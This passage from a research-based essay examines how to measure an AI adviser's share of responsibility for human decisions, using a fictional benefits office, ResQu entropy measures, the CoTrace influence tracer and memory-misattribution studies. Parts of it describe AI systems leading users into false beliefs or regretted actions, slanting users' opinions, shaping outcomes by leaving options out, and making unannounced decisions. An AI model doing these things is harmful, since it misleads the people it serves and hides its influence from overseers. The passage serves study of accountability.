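An officer who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends gets a share of zero, because the recommendation still predicts every ruling, but few people would say this officer had no part in the decisions.

The human share can also change while the officer's willingness to override stays the same. If the AI recommended approval on 90 claims instead of 50, and the officer still overrode 16 percent of each kind of recommendation, the human share would rise to 82 percent. Most claims would then end in approval, so the rulings would be fairly easy to guess without the recommendation, and knowing it would help less.

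The analyst must also decide what counts as the AI's output. The general version of ResQu includes everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended. Suppose the benefits AI labels 60 of its recommendations "confident" and 40 "unsure", and all 16 overrides fall on the unsure ones. The labels make the rulings easier to predict, so including them in the output would lower the human share from 63 percent to 39, even though the rulings are the same.

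### What the model predicts

Without a record of decisions, a researcher has to work out how often the person and the machine would agree. Douer and Meyer do this for a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator decides whether to engage them. They use signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells two kinds of object apart when the evidence is ambiguous. Targets tend to give higher readings than non-targets, but the two bell-shaped distributions of readings overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of these distributions, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer treats something as a target, and it depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

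The ideal operator in this model knows how reliable the machine is, has evidence independent of the machine's, and combines the two sources of evidence perfectly. If the operator and the machine also weigh errors the same way, the human share depends mainly on their relative sensitivity. It is below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. It is nearly 100 percent when the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the machine.

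When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are good at the task, and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor. A poor machine adds little to even a poor operator's judgment, so the operator mostly relies on their own.

The human share rises when the operator and the machine weigh errors differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10 percent if their response criteria are similar, but 40 to 50 percent if the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. For example, an operator who badly wants to avoid hitting civilians has reason to resist a machine designed to miss as few targets as possible, even if the machine is more sensitive.

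These figures depend on the assumption that the evidence follows bell curves, as the benefits office example shows. If half the claims deserve approval and both kinds of error are equally bad, an officer who is right on 70 percent of claims alone has a sensitivity of about 1.05, and an AI that is right on 80 percent has a sensitivity of about 1.68. The model's ideal officer would then override about 7 recommendations in 100, get about 82 rulings right and have a human share of 36 percent. The fictional officer does better than this ideal, overriding 16 and getting 86 right. That is possible if the officer has conclusive evidence on some claims, such as a bank statement the AI misread, and almost none on others. Conclusive evidence is rare in the model because its bell curves overlap so much.

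### How people behaved in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave like the ideal operator. Sixty students played factory inspectors rejecting defective items. On each trial they saw a rectangle, which tended to be longer if the item was defective, and a red or green light from an automatic classifier. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. The researchers set the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student worked with a weaker and a stronger classifier, and had 50 practice trials with each before the 50 that counted.

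In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version of the task with two strong classifiers. One weighed errors as the students did. The other was far more cautious, showing a red light for nearly every defective item but also for 65 percent of the good ones.

| Student's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
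| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model puts the conditions in nearly the right order. Even with a correlation this high, the predicted shares can still be far off. When weak inspectors used a strong classifier, their measured share was more than three times the prediction in both experiments.

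Those students trusted themselves too much. In the first experiment, their combined performance with the strong classifier corresponded to a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Much of their extra share therefore came from overriding a classifier that was right more often than they were.

The students also rated how much they had relied on each classifier. Their average ratings correlated closely with the measured shares (0.94). But further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much the students had contributed. If the same is true of benefits officers, an AI that looks impressive could lead them to underestimate their own contribution.

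In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one participant made decisions with an automated aid while another watched. Both judged the decision maker's share of responsibility similarly overall, but the observers did not take enough account of the system's abilities. The decision makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations.

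### A share of zero in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a fault in one of the 30 sensors produces an alert for a container that still holds milk.

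About 99.975 percent of the alerts are correct. The operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. After an alert, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8 percent even if the operator believes it still holds milk. Flushing it would then cost an average of 11 shekels in wasted milk and detergent, while checking would cost an average of 748 in lost production. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert. Under that policy, the alert completely determines what the operator does, so the human share is zero.

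The researchers calculated this figure from the best policy and did not record what operators did. An operator who sometimes went to check would have a share above zero and would, on average, cost the factory money.

The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. One of them, a control-room operator, thought the person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues treat these answers as anecdotal, but see a tendency in them to blame individuals for outcomes that their circumstances largely determined.

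The supervisor's view is easier to defend than the zero suggests, because the zero describes the best response to alerts in general, when the operator has only an ordinary memory of the containers. In this case, a colleague had filled the container about half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts four hours on average. At the factory's average costs, checking is worthwhile if the operator's evidence is at least about 600 times as likely with milk in the container as with none. Knowing when the colleague had filled it might well have been strong enough evidence. The operator didn't know but, as the supervisor pointed out, could have called and asked.

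### Single decisions and changing conditions

Entropy cannot be calculated from a single past decision, because that decision alone does not show how likely the alternative was. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the original ratio for a long record of past decisions but proposes two new measures for a single one.

One of these compares three estimates of the probability that, say, an alarm is genuine. The first uses only the system's information, the second only the person's own, and the third combines both. If *D* is the distance between two estimates, then

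human share = *D*(combined, system only) / [*D*(combined, system only) + *D*(combined, human only)].

The distance is the standard Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical estimates to 1 for estimates with no overlap. In the researchers' example, the system's alert alone implies a 72 percent chance that the alarm is genuine, the person's observation alone implies 1 percent, and the two together imply 8 percent. The combined estimate is almost four times as far from the system's estimate as from the person's, so the human share is 79 percent. When both sources support the same estimate, each gets a 50 percent share.

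This would give the claimant a figure for one denial, but the figure would describe how a perfectly rational officer would have used the evidence. An officer who read a decisive document and then signed whatever the AI recommended would still get credit for the document. The agency would also have to quantify how strongly each piece of evidence supported denial, which is much harder for a file of letters than for a sensor reading.

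The other new measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew. It equals *e* raised to the power of the chosen action's expected payoff minus the best action's. In the same example, the person rejected an alarm that turned out to be genuine. An 8 percent chance that it was genuine was too low to justify accepting it, so the rejection still scores 100 percent, and the person is fairly not penalized for bad luck.

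However, the score depends on the payoff units. In the paper's example, an action scores 78 percent because its expected payoff is about 0.24 below the best. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the choice unchanged but lower the score to 9 percent.

The original ratio also requires stable behaviour. Douer and Meyer assume that the probabilities do not drift over time (stationarity) and that an analyst can learn them from a long enough record. They also assume that the analyst knows the relevant distributions or can estimate them. The first assumption would fail in a benefits office whenever the officer learned from experience, the rules changed or the supplier updated the AI. The researchers suggest calculating the share for stable periods and checking how much it changes with different inputs.

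*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions during which conditions change. The model uses the strength of causation instead of stable long-run frequencies. In the paper's test case, a machine needs high sensitivity to have much influence, but even a very sensitive machine is unlikely to move a highly sensitive person from their original position. Fatigue lowers a person's sensitivity, which can sharply change how much the machine influences them, an effect Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". A benefits officer might contribute a lot to the morning's rulings and much less to those made late in the afternoon, and a daily average would hide the change.

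### Agreement, influence and noise

Suppose an officer rules on 100 claims without seeing the AI's recommendations and agrees with 84 of them. If the disagreements are evenly spread, this officer's share is also 63 percent, and ResQu attributes the other 37 percent to recommendations the officer never saw. With one recommendation and one ruling, the human share is 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association. An officer and an AI that read the same file will often agree because the file supports the same answer.

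The bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how large this error can be. Applying the ResQu ratio to the trial's rounded rates gives a human share of about 92 percent for judges who never saw the recommendation, though the correct figure for influence would be 100 percent. The share for judges who did see it is about 83 percent. The 9-percentage-point difference between the two groups is a better guide to the recommendation's influence than the 17 points implied by the ResQu ratio for the judges who saw it.

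A control group of this kind is one remedy. Another is to vary the AI's output independently of the claims, for example by giving officers test files with randomly chosen recommendations. Any association between recommendation and ruling would then reflect the recommendation's influence on the officer. But officers might soon notice that the advice was worthless and stop following it, so the test would have to be short or use only claims that could reasonably go either way.

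ResQu also credits the AI with everything that the AI and the officer have in common. Suppose we start instead with the officer's initial view and credit the AI with the remaining uncertainty about the ruling. If the AI changed 20 rulings, 18 for the better and 2 for the worse, the office's totals would stay the same. The officer's initial view would then match the final ruling on 80 of the 100 claims, and if the changes were evenly spread, the AI's part would be 72 percent of the uncertainty. The officer's part was 63 percent in the original calculation. Together they add up to 135 percent, so calling the 63 percent a share depends on starting with the AI.

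The measure also counts noise as human contribution. An officer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for each claim would have a human share of 100 percent and would get about half the rulings wrong. Douer and Meyer's theoretical figures avoid this problem by assuming an ideal operator, but shares calculated from real behaviour do not. Ordinary mistakes can also count as contribution, as they did for the students who overrode the stronger classifier too often.

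Even so, the coin-tossing officer controls the rulings, since nothing the AI recommends affects them. If an agency only wants to know whether its officers are just copying the AI, a high share is relevant evidence. A low share is harder to interpret, because an officer who checks every file carefully will also agree with a very accurate AI most of the time.

### What useful information does each party add?

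The coin-tossing officer scores well because ResQu measures uncertainty about the ruling. We could instead measure uncertainty about the correct answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that if we score probability forecasts by logarithmic loss, the value of information is how much it reduces the entropy of the correct answer. If errors fall equally on approvals and denials, the officer's solo rulings reduce that entropy by 0.12 bits per claim, the AI's recommendations by 0.28, the officer's rulings with advice by 0.42, and the coin's rulings by zero.

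Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, extend this approach to other ways of scoring decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how each signal relates to the correct answer. *R*(*V*) is the best average score this person could achieve with the information *V*. The value that *V* adds to a party's decisions *D* is then

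*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*).

Suppose each correct ruling scores one point. With only the AI's recommendations, the ideal decision-maker gets 80 claims right. If they also know the officer's final rulings, they should side with the officer whenever the officer and the AI differ, because 11 of the 16 overrides were right. That gets 86 claims right, so the officer's rulings add 6 points, whereas rulings made by tossing a coin would add none.

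The result changes if we use the rulings the officer would make alone. When these conflict with the AI's recommendations, the AI is right more often, so an ideal decision-maker who sees only the two yes-or-no answers should always follow the AI. If each is as reliable on approvals as on denials, the officer's solo rulings add nothing to the AI's 80. The real officer reaches 86 by knowing things that "approve" or "deny" leaves out, such as how sure the officer is of each judgment. An agency that wanted to use this measure should therefore record the officer's confidence too.

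Guo and colleagues reanalysed data, including confidence ratings, from an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. On a scale where 0 is no information and 100 is everything in the data, the AI's predictions scored about 65, the first answers 15 and the final answers 30. The final answers therefore contained less than half as much useful information as the AI's predictions.

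The comparison also suggested that the participants could have gained more than the AI from information about flickering faces, while the AI could have gained more from information about whether a person in the video had dark skin.

The researchers compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with five AI models' predictions of whether patients had heart problems. Every model added at least 20 percent of the total available information value to the reports, and the reports added something to every model. That is a good reason to combine them, although it does not show that radiologists would use the predictions well.

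*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the AI's additional information and a penalty for using it badly. One cause of the penalty is "correlation neglect", in which people treat advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they already know. For example, an officer who has noticed a missing payslip may become too confident when the AI recommends denial for the same reason. In the paper's model, a weak AI that shares a moderate amount of evidence with the person can make decisions worse, even though its advice contains new information.

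Guo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people made decisions with and without AI models. The participants improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI had more information that they lacked. They also improved more when the researchers explained where that information came from.

The explanation adapts SHAP, a common Shapley-based method, to show how much each feature of a case contributes to the useful information that the prediction adds to the human's decision. In one example, a model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The defendant's one prior charge changed the prediction by 0.139 but added only about 0.007 to its information value. A feature can therefore strongly affect what an AI recommends without making the recommendation much more useful.

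Information value depends on how we score the decisions. A manager who thinks a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful approval might rank two AIs differently from one who treats the errors equally. Guo and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison under a wide range of scoring rules. In the X-ray study, one model added the most information under all of them, so it could be chosen without first agreeing on how bad each error is.

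However, Guo and colleagues' framework does not measure influence. They warn that it can't establish that a person used a particular piece of information, since the person may have had equivalent information from elsewhere. If the officer already denies every claim with a missing signature, telling the ideal decision-maker about missing signatures adds nothing beyond what the officer's rulings already provide, whether the officer found the problem in the file or learned about it from the AI.

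## Can the AI's influence be traced through the conversation and the person's own account?

If an officer denies a claim because of a missing signature, a record of the conversation can show whether the officer or the AI mentioned the signature first, which a table of recommendations and rulings cannot. Political scientists often use detailed records this way to explain a single event, a method they call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which investigators select and analyse in light of their questions and hypotheses.

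Collier describes four ways a piece of evidence can test a hypothesis. In a hoop test, the evidence must be present if the hypothesis is true. Its absence eliminates the hypothesis, but its presence only means the hypothesis could still be true. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, gives the example of timing, since a cause must come before its effect. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence would be hard to explain if the hypothesis were false. Finding it strongly supports the hypothesis, while not finding it weakens the hypothesis only modestly. A straw-in-the-wind test makes the hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, but a single piece of evidence rarely does both.

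### Testing one denial

Suppose someone applies for housing support and sends in three months of bank statements. The officer tells the AI that the claim looks fine and asks whether anything stands out. The AI replies that $450 arrives on the first of every month and that the application doesn't mention it. The officer asks whether this counts as income, and the AI answers that regular payments usually do. Four minutes later the officer denies the claim for undeclared income. The officer writes in the file, "Was going to approve until the AI spotted the deposits."

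The hypothesis is that the AI's remark about the deposits turned an approval into a denial.

| Evidence | Test | What it does for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The officer read the remark before denying the claim | Hoop | Keeps it alive; the opposite order would have eliminated it |
| The denial gives the deposits as its reason | Hoop | Keeps it alive; a denial for some unrelated reason would have counted heavily against it |
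| The officer began by calling the claim fine | Straw in the wind | Supports it slightly, since the officer may not have read the statements yet |
| The note describes a plan to approve | Smoking gun | Supports it strongly |

The main rival explanation is that the officer would have found the deposits anyway. If the office's checklist requires officers to read every bank statement before ruling, the AI may only have saved the officer a few minutes. The first three pieces of evidence fit this explanation just as well. The note is evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence, because an officer who was about to approve the claim might still have gone through the checklist first.

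Collier points out that the same evidence can count as a different test depending on what the investigator already knows. If officers in this office habitually mention the AI to deflect complaints, the note is closer to a straw-in-the-wind test. In a 2019 addendum to the article, he recommends later work that uses Bayesian probability to treat the strength of the tests as a matter of degree.

In the earlier trial, for example, officers denied 90 percent of claims when the AI recommended denial and 60 percent when they had no advice. If a recommendation to deny never causes an officer to approve a claim they would otherwise have denied, an investigator who knows nothing else about a denial that followed such a recommendation would start with a 33 percent probability that it depended on the AI. The frequencies in the next table are invented.

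| Evidence | How often it appears when the AI changed the ruling | How often it appears when it didn't | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer opened the AI's message | 100% | 80% | 38% | 0% |
| The officer wrote of having planned to approve | 30% | 3% | 83% | 27% |

Opening the message is a hoop test. An unopened message rules out the AI's influence, but an opened one barely changes the probability of it. The officer's statement is a smoking gun only because officers in this example rarely make it falsely, and an investigator would need some evidence of that.

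### How much can a record of the steps prove?

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show mathematically that even a very complete log usually wouldn't make the cause obvious. They assume that a cause affects an outcome only through a chain of intermediate steps, and that researchers know from experiments how strongly each step affects the next.

In their example, a trial shows that a medicine raises the proportion of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. Based on the trial alone, the probability that the medicine caused her good health is between 50 and 100 percent. Even if researchers could observe an unlimited number of equally strong steps between the medicine and her health, and every one went as expected, the lower limit would rise only to 58 percent.

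The gain is smaller still for the benefits office. The trial gives a range of 33 to 44 percent. With an unlimited chain of favourable steps of the same kind, Dawid and colleagues' formulas narrow it to 36 to 42 percent.

One well-chosen step can be more informative than many ordinary ones. Suppose officers telephone a claimant's employer only if the AI recommends denial, and always deny the claim after calling. To match the trial results, they must call on three quarters of the claims where the AI recommends denial. If the log shows a call, the probability that the denial depended on the recommendation is exactly 40 percent, because officers would have denied 60 percent of such claims without calling. Dawid and colleagues prove that no set of favourable steps could guarantee a higher probability. If the log shows no call, the probability is zero, because the recommendation could affect the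 ruling only through a call.

They conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests. This seems right, and it explains why the officer's note was much more informative than the rest of the record. In the note, the officer reported what they would have done without the AI's remark, rather than a step between the remark and the denial. The note's value therefore depends on whether officers know what they would have done.

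Dawid and colleagues also find that investigators can usually learn more from knowing the conditions under which a cause has an effect than from observing further steps. Suppose officers working alone never deny claims from people with three months of complete statements. If an officer denies such a claim after the AI recommends denial, the recommendation must have been necessary. The evidence for this comes from other claims and can't be found in the conversation.

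An investigator who can check only one step should choose one whose result is in doubt. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes, in which each has a 99.5 percent chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.5 percent chance if it doesn't. If the first and last have both fallen, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1 percent. Learning that the second domino also fell raises this minimum only to 46.3 percent, because its fall was expected, whereas learning that the middle one fell raises it to 50.1 percent. In the office, confirming that the AI's message reached the officer's screen would likewise add little, because that result is also expected.

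### From edit logs to goals

Software can collect some of this evidence automatically. Kim and colleagues describe DraftMarks as a tool that shows readers of a jointly written text who wrote, edited or substantially shaped each passage. Agent Trace, a specification from the coding company Cursor, is meant to record which code an AI generated as a project changes. Such records are good evidence of who produced the words or code, but weaker evidence of who decided what the words should say. If the officer dictates every reason for a denial and the AI types the letter, an edit log will attribute nearly all of it to the AI.

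Kim and colleagues built CoTrace to look for influence on goals instead. They describe a goal as a desired outcome, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, with yes-or-no requirements, such as whether it includes a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace works through a conversation in four stages.

1. A language model reads the conversation in blocks of four turns and splits each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and identifies the outcomes that the parties are working towards.
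2. The model lists the requirements for each outcome and links them to the actions that created, revised or deleted them.
3. The software finds earlier turns whose wording is similar in meaning to the turn where a requirement appeared. For each action in those turns, the model decides whether it influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. Direct influence scores 4 or 5 and indirect influence scores from 1 to 3.
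4. The software adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

If *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of action *a* on requirement *r*, the contribution of speaker *p* in a given role is

*M*(*p*, role, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*),

where the sum covers all the actions that *p* performed in that role. Adding these figures across requirements gives each speaker's total for the outcome.

Suppose the benefits officer asks the AI to draft the denial letter and insists that the letter mention the monthly deposits. The officer's instruction created that requirement, so it scores 5. The AI's earlier remark prompted the instruction without stating it, so the model might give the remark 3 for strong indirect influence. If both actions count as shaping the goal, the officer has 5/8 of the shaping, or about 63 percent, and the AI has the rest. But the model could also reasonably treat the remark as information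 that neither shaped the goal nor carried it out, which would make the AI's share zero.

CoTrace would leave out the most important part of this conversation, the recommendation to deny and the denial itself, because it instructs its model not to treat advice or one-off decisions as requirements. It could trace who decided what the letter had to contain, but an agency would have to redesign it to trace who shaped the ruling.

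### What CoTrace found

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and for nearly all the work of carrying out the goals. An abstract for the same paper on a conference website gives the AI's share of goal shaping as about 10 percent "at the macro level".

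The AI rarely set the overall outcome, contributed more to subgoals, and contributed most to individual requirements. In technical work, it often added conditions that users seldom specified, such as checks that a program runs correctly. In data analysis, it eventually created more requirements than the users did.

The AI often influenced the users' own requirements too. Kim and colleagues examined 30 user requirements that CoTrace had marked as indirectly influenced by the AI. In 60 percent of them, the user was asking for a change or addition to something the AI had supplied, such as a draft or a plan. An officer who reads the AI's draft ruling and asks for a clearer explanation of the rules is doing the same, and might never have thought to ask without the draft.

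The researchers also compared the chatbot conversations with logs of AI agents, which can act in a shared workspace as well as send messages. The table shows the percentage of requirements that the AI created.

| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

These logs came from different users and systems, so Kim and colleagues also ran 288 simulated collaborations in which language models played both parts. The tasks and tools stayed the same, but in half the runs the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool. The assistant contributed directly to 43 percent of the requirements with that rule and 25 percent without it.

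CoTrace counts only goals that somebody states. An agent that silently chooses a statistical method has made a decision about the work without creating a requirement that CoTrace can find. Such decisions may help explain the agents' lower figures, though Kim and colleagues may be partly right that the agents show less initiative in shaping goals. The simulation supports this explanation, because the extra messages gave the assistant a chance to announce plans that it might otherwise have carried out without mentioning them. An agency that compared two systems with CoTrace could easily conclude that the less talkative one had less influence.

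When the simulated users gave vaguer instructions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent. A CoTrace score therefore also depends on how people phrase their requests. It describes a particular way of working with an AI and would be a poor guide to the AI's influence in general.

### An influence label is a judgment about text

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations by hand and accepted 97 percent of the goals, 92 percent of the requirements and 95 percent of the influence labels. In a separate user study, participants rated their agreement with the analysis of their own conversations above 4 out of 5 on average. Of the nine influence labels the researcher rejected, six credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirement, but CoTrace gave the user the main credit.

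Different language models can also produce different labels. GPT-5.2, the main model in the study, traced 37 percent of requirements to the AI, whereas the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77 percent. Larger models agreed better. With the requirements held fixed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations similarly by how much users shaped the goals, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Kim and colleagues corrupted up to 30 percent of the labels at random, and their main findings held in at least 86 percent of the trials. But this doesn't test for a model that consistently credits one party, which would shift every figure the same way instead of tending to cancel out as random errors do.

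None of these checks tests whether the influence was real. The researcher who approved a label used the same conversation as the model and agreed that one remark seemed to lead to another. That conversation couldn't show what the user would have asked for without the AI's remark. In the invented conversation, almost any reader would link the denial to the AI's remark about the deposits, even if the officer would have found the deposits five minutes later anyway. CoTrace's scores measure how strongly the text suggests influence. They estimate the difference the AI made only if apparent influence usually matches real influence, which a researcher could test by rerunning conversations with selected remarks removed.

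A conversation also omits most of what people think. One participant in the user study planned a trip by choosing among the AI's suggestions, and CoTrace reported that this person had done nothing. The participant objected that the tool couldn't detect "the cognitive work of choosing between the items." A benefits officer who reads a whole file and then types "deny" would have the same complaint.

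### Showing people the trace

The ten people in the user study each planned a trip with an AI and rated their own and the AI's contributions before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their average rating of their own part in carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points, and their rating of the AI's part rose by 0.5.

The ratings of goal shaping are less clear. Participants changed their ratings by an average of 1.6 points, but some raised them and others lowered them, so the average rating fell by only 0.4. The analysis evidently made people reconsider, and nine of the ten said it helped them notice something new. One was surprised by how many decisions the AI had made without being told to. But the study had no independent measure of the AI's influence, so it can't establish that the second ratings were more accurate.

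In a separate exercise, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed two students' conversations with an AI about the same assignment. After using CoTrace, they revised their estimates of how much a student had relied on the AI in three of four cases. They then disagreed about how to act on the evidence, and one gave a student a score of 0 while the other left the same student's score at 100.

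### When users give the AI as their reason

People sometimes say that they acted because of an AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such statements in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They were studying disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to believe something false, to make value judgments that aren't really their own, or to act against their own values. They mostly measured only the potential for this, because they could seldom tell from a conversation what a person values or does afterwards. Where the potential was at least moderate, they also had a language model look for evidence that the harm had happened.

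For actions, the model could count a case only if explicit evidence showed that the user had acted because of something the AI wrote in that conversation. The user also had to express regret or resentment, or recognise that the action didn't reflect their own judgment. A user who wrote "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would qualify. A user who regretted a terrible decision from last week but didn't mention the AI would not, nor would one who had only discussed a decision or announced a plan. If the evidence was unclear, the default answer was "unknown".

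By this standard, roughly 270 of 1.5 million conversations (0.018 percent) contained an action the AI had distorted. Sharma and colleagues say their estimates are probably a lower bound, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Others may not realise anything went wrong. Most users who had come to hold false beliefs with the AI's encouragement expressed continued belief rather than regret. The model could still count those cases because the rule for beliefs didn't require regret.

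The rule for actions works like a smoking-gun test, in which a positive result is strong evidence of the AI's influence but a negative result is little evidence against it. That suits researchers who want to avoid accusing an AI of harm it didn't cause, but it would be a bad way to estimate how often AI affects benefits decisions. In the note about the deposits, the officer clearly gives the AI as the reason for the denial, but the rule would not count it because the officer expresses no regret.

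Even a positive result doesn't fully establish that the AI made the difference. The user who sent the AI's email might have written an equally damaging one alone. People also have a motive to blame an adviser when things go badly. The user's explicit statement is better evidence than a reader's impression of the conversation, but it is still one person's account of what they would otherwise have done.

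### Options that nobody mentioned

An AI can also influence a decision by leaving something out. Suppose the benefits rules contain a hardship exemption for people with a small undeclared income. The AI never mentions it, and the officer denies the claim without thinking of it. If the officer would have found the exemption by working through the rules without the AI, the omission changed the ruling. No sentence in the conversation concerns the exemption, so CoTrace has nothing to label. The officer can't report the influence either, having never considered the exemption.

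An investigator can find an omission like this only by comparing the conversation with something outside it. The rulebook would show that the exemption was available. Rulings by officers working without the AI would show how often they remember to apply it. If they almost never do, the AI's silence made little difference compared with having no AI, though it might still matter compared with having a better one.

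Records can also have gaps for more ordinary reasons. Ye warns that workers may avoid logged systems if visible AI use reduces their professional credit. An officer who consults a private chatbot would then appear in the agency's log to have decided alone.

### Do people remember what came from the AI?

Officers could fill some of these gaps by describing how they reached a decision, but there is reason to doubt that they know. The student inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment, for instance, seem to have judged how much they relied on a classifier partly by how good they thought it was.

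A large experiment on memory gives stronger grounds for caution. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each participant produced 40 ideas of a few words each, half alone and half by copying from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half of the time. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI support.

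The researchers estimated how often people were right about where an idea came from.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |

The second row is the most worrying for the benefits office. When the AI supplied the idea and participants put it into words, they did worse than guessing, which suggests that they usually took the AI's idea for their own. An officer who learns about the deposits from the AI and then writes the ruling themselves is in a similar position. If the claimant appeals a month later, the officer may sincerely remember spotting the deposits.

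Participants also sometimes credited the AI with their own ideas. When they had an idea themselves and the AI wrote the sentence, they were wrong about the source of the idea more than a third of the time. An agency therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that people always claim too much credit.

One likely explanation is that people work out where an idea came from instead of remembering it. Psychologists who study source memory think that when a memory's details are faint, people rely on cues such as how familiar something feels or how easily it comes to mind. Participants in this experiment saw only the sentence, not the original idea, so they may have recognised their own style and assumed that the idea was theirs too. That would explain why they did much better when the idea and the sentence had the same source.

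People made similar mistakes long before chatbots. Zindulka and colleagues describe an experiment in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later misattributed much of the material.

Participants in the AI experiment were also overconfident, overestimating the number of ideas they had attributed correctly by 12 percent and the number of sentences by 6 percent. An officer's certainty at an appeal hearing would therefore be weak evidence that the officer's account is accurate.

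Officers might do better than the participants, who had no stake in the solutions and produced all 40 in a little over an hour. An officer might remember an unusual claim much more clearly. But officers handle many similar files, and their conversations with an AI mix the two parties' ideas, which the experiment kept apart. It would be safest for officers to record their reasons the same day and check the log before giving evidence.

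### Remembering the source is not the same as knowing the effect

Even an officer who remembered the source of every idea could not tell from that alone how much the AI mattered. The officer might remember who mentioned the deposits and still be wrong about whether they would have found the deposits alone. An AI can also change how someone thinks about a subject without contributing a specific idea that the person could later trace.

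This is a concern with writing assistants that favour one side of an issue. Zindulka and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and others that found language models can influence users' opinions. They also describe a brainstorming experiment with a chatbot that took a position for or against the topic. People's ideas reflected the chatbot's values, and people felt less ownership of their ideas when they used AI. But they can't tell from that feeling which of their views would have been different without the AI.

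Velez and colleagues' persuasion experiment had a control group, so it didn't depend on people noticing that they had been persuaded.

A benefits agency could use the same method to check its officers' accounts. In the earlier trial, between 30 and 40 of every 90 denials depended on the AI's recommendation. If officers record their reasons for each denial and say the AI changed their mind in only 12 of the 90, they must have missed at least 18 cases. If they say it did in 50, at least 10 of those reports must be wrong. The agency still wouldn't know which reports to believe, but it could better judge how much weight to give a note like the one about the deposits.

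## Do these measures still make sense when the adviser is a chatbot?

So far, the AI in the fictional benefits office has read each claim and given one recommendation, which the officer accepts or overrides. A chatbot's advice develops over several messages and depends partly on what the officer writes. This makes four assumptions behind the measures harder to defend: that the AI has one fixed output, that it is clear what would have happened without the AI, that the officer and the AI make separate contributions, and that the officer stays the same.

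### Advice that adapts to the person

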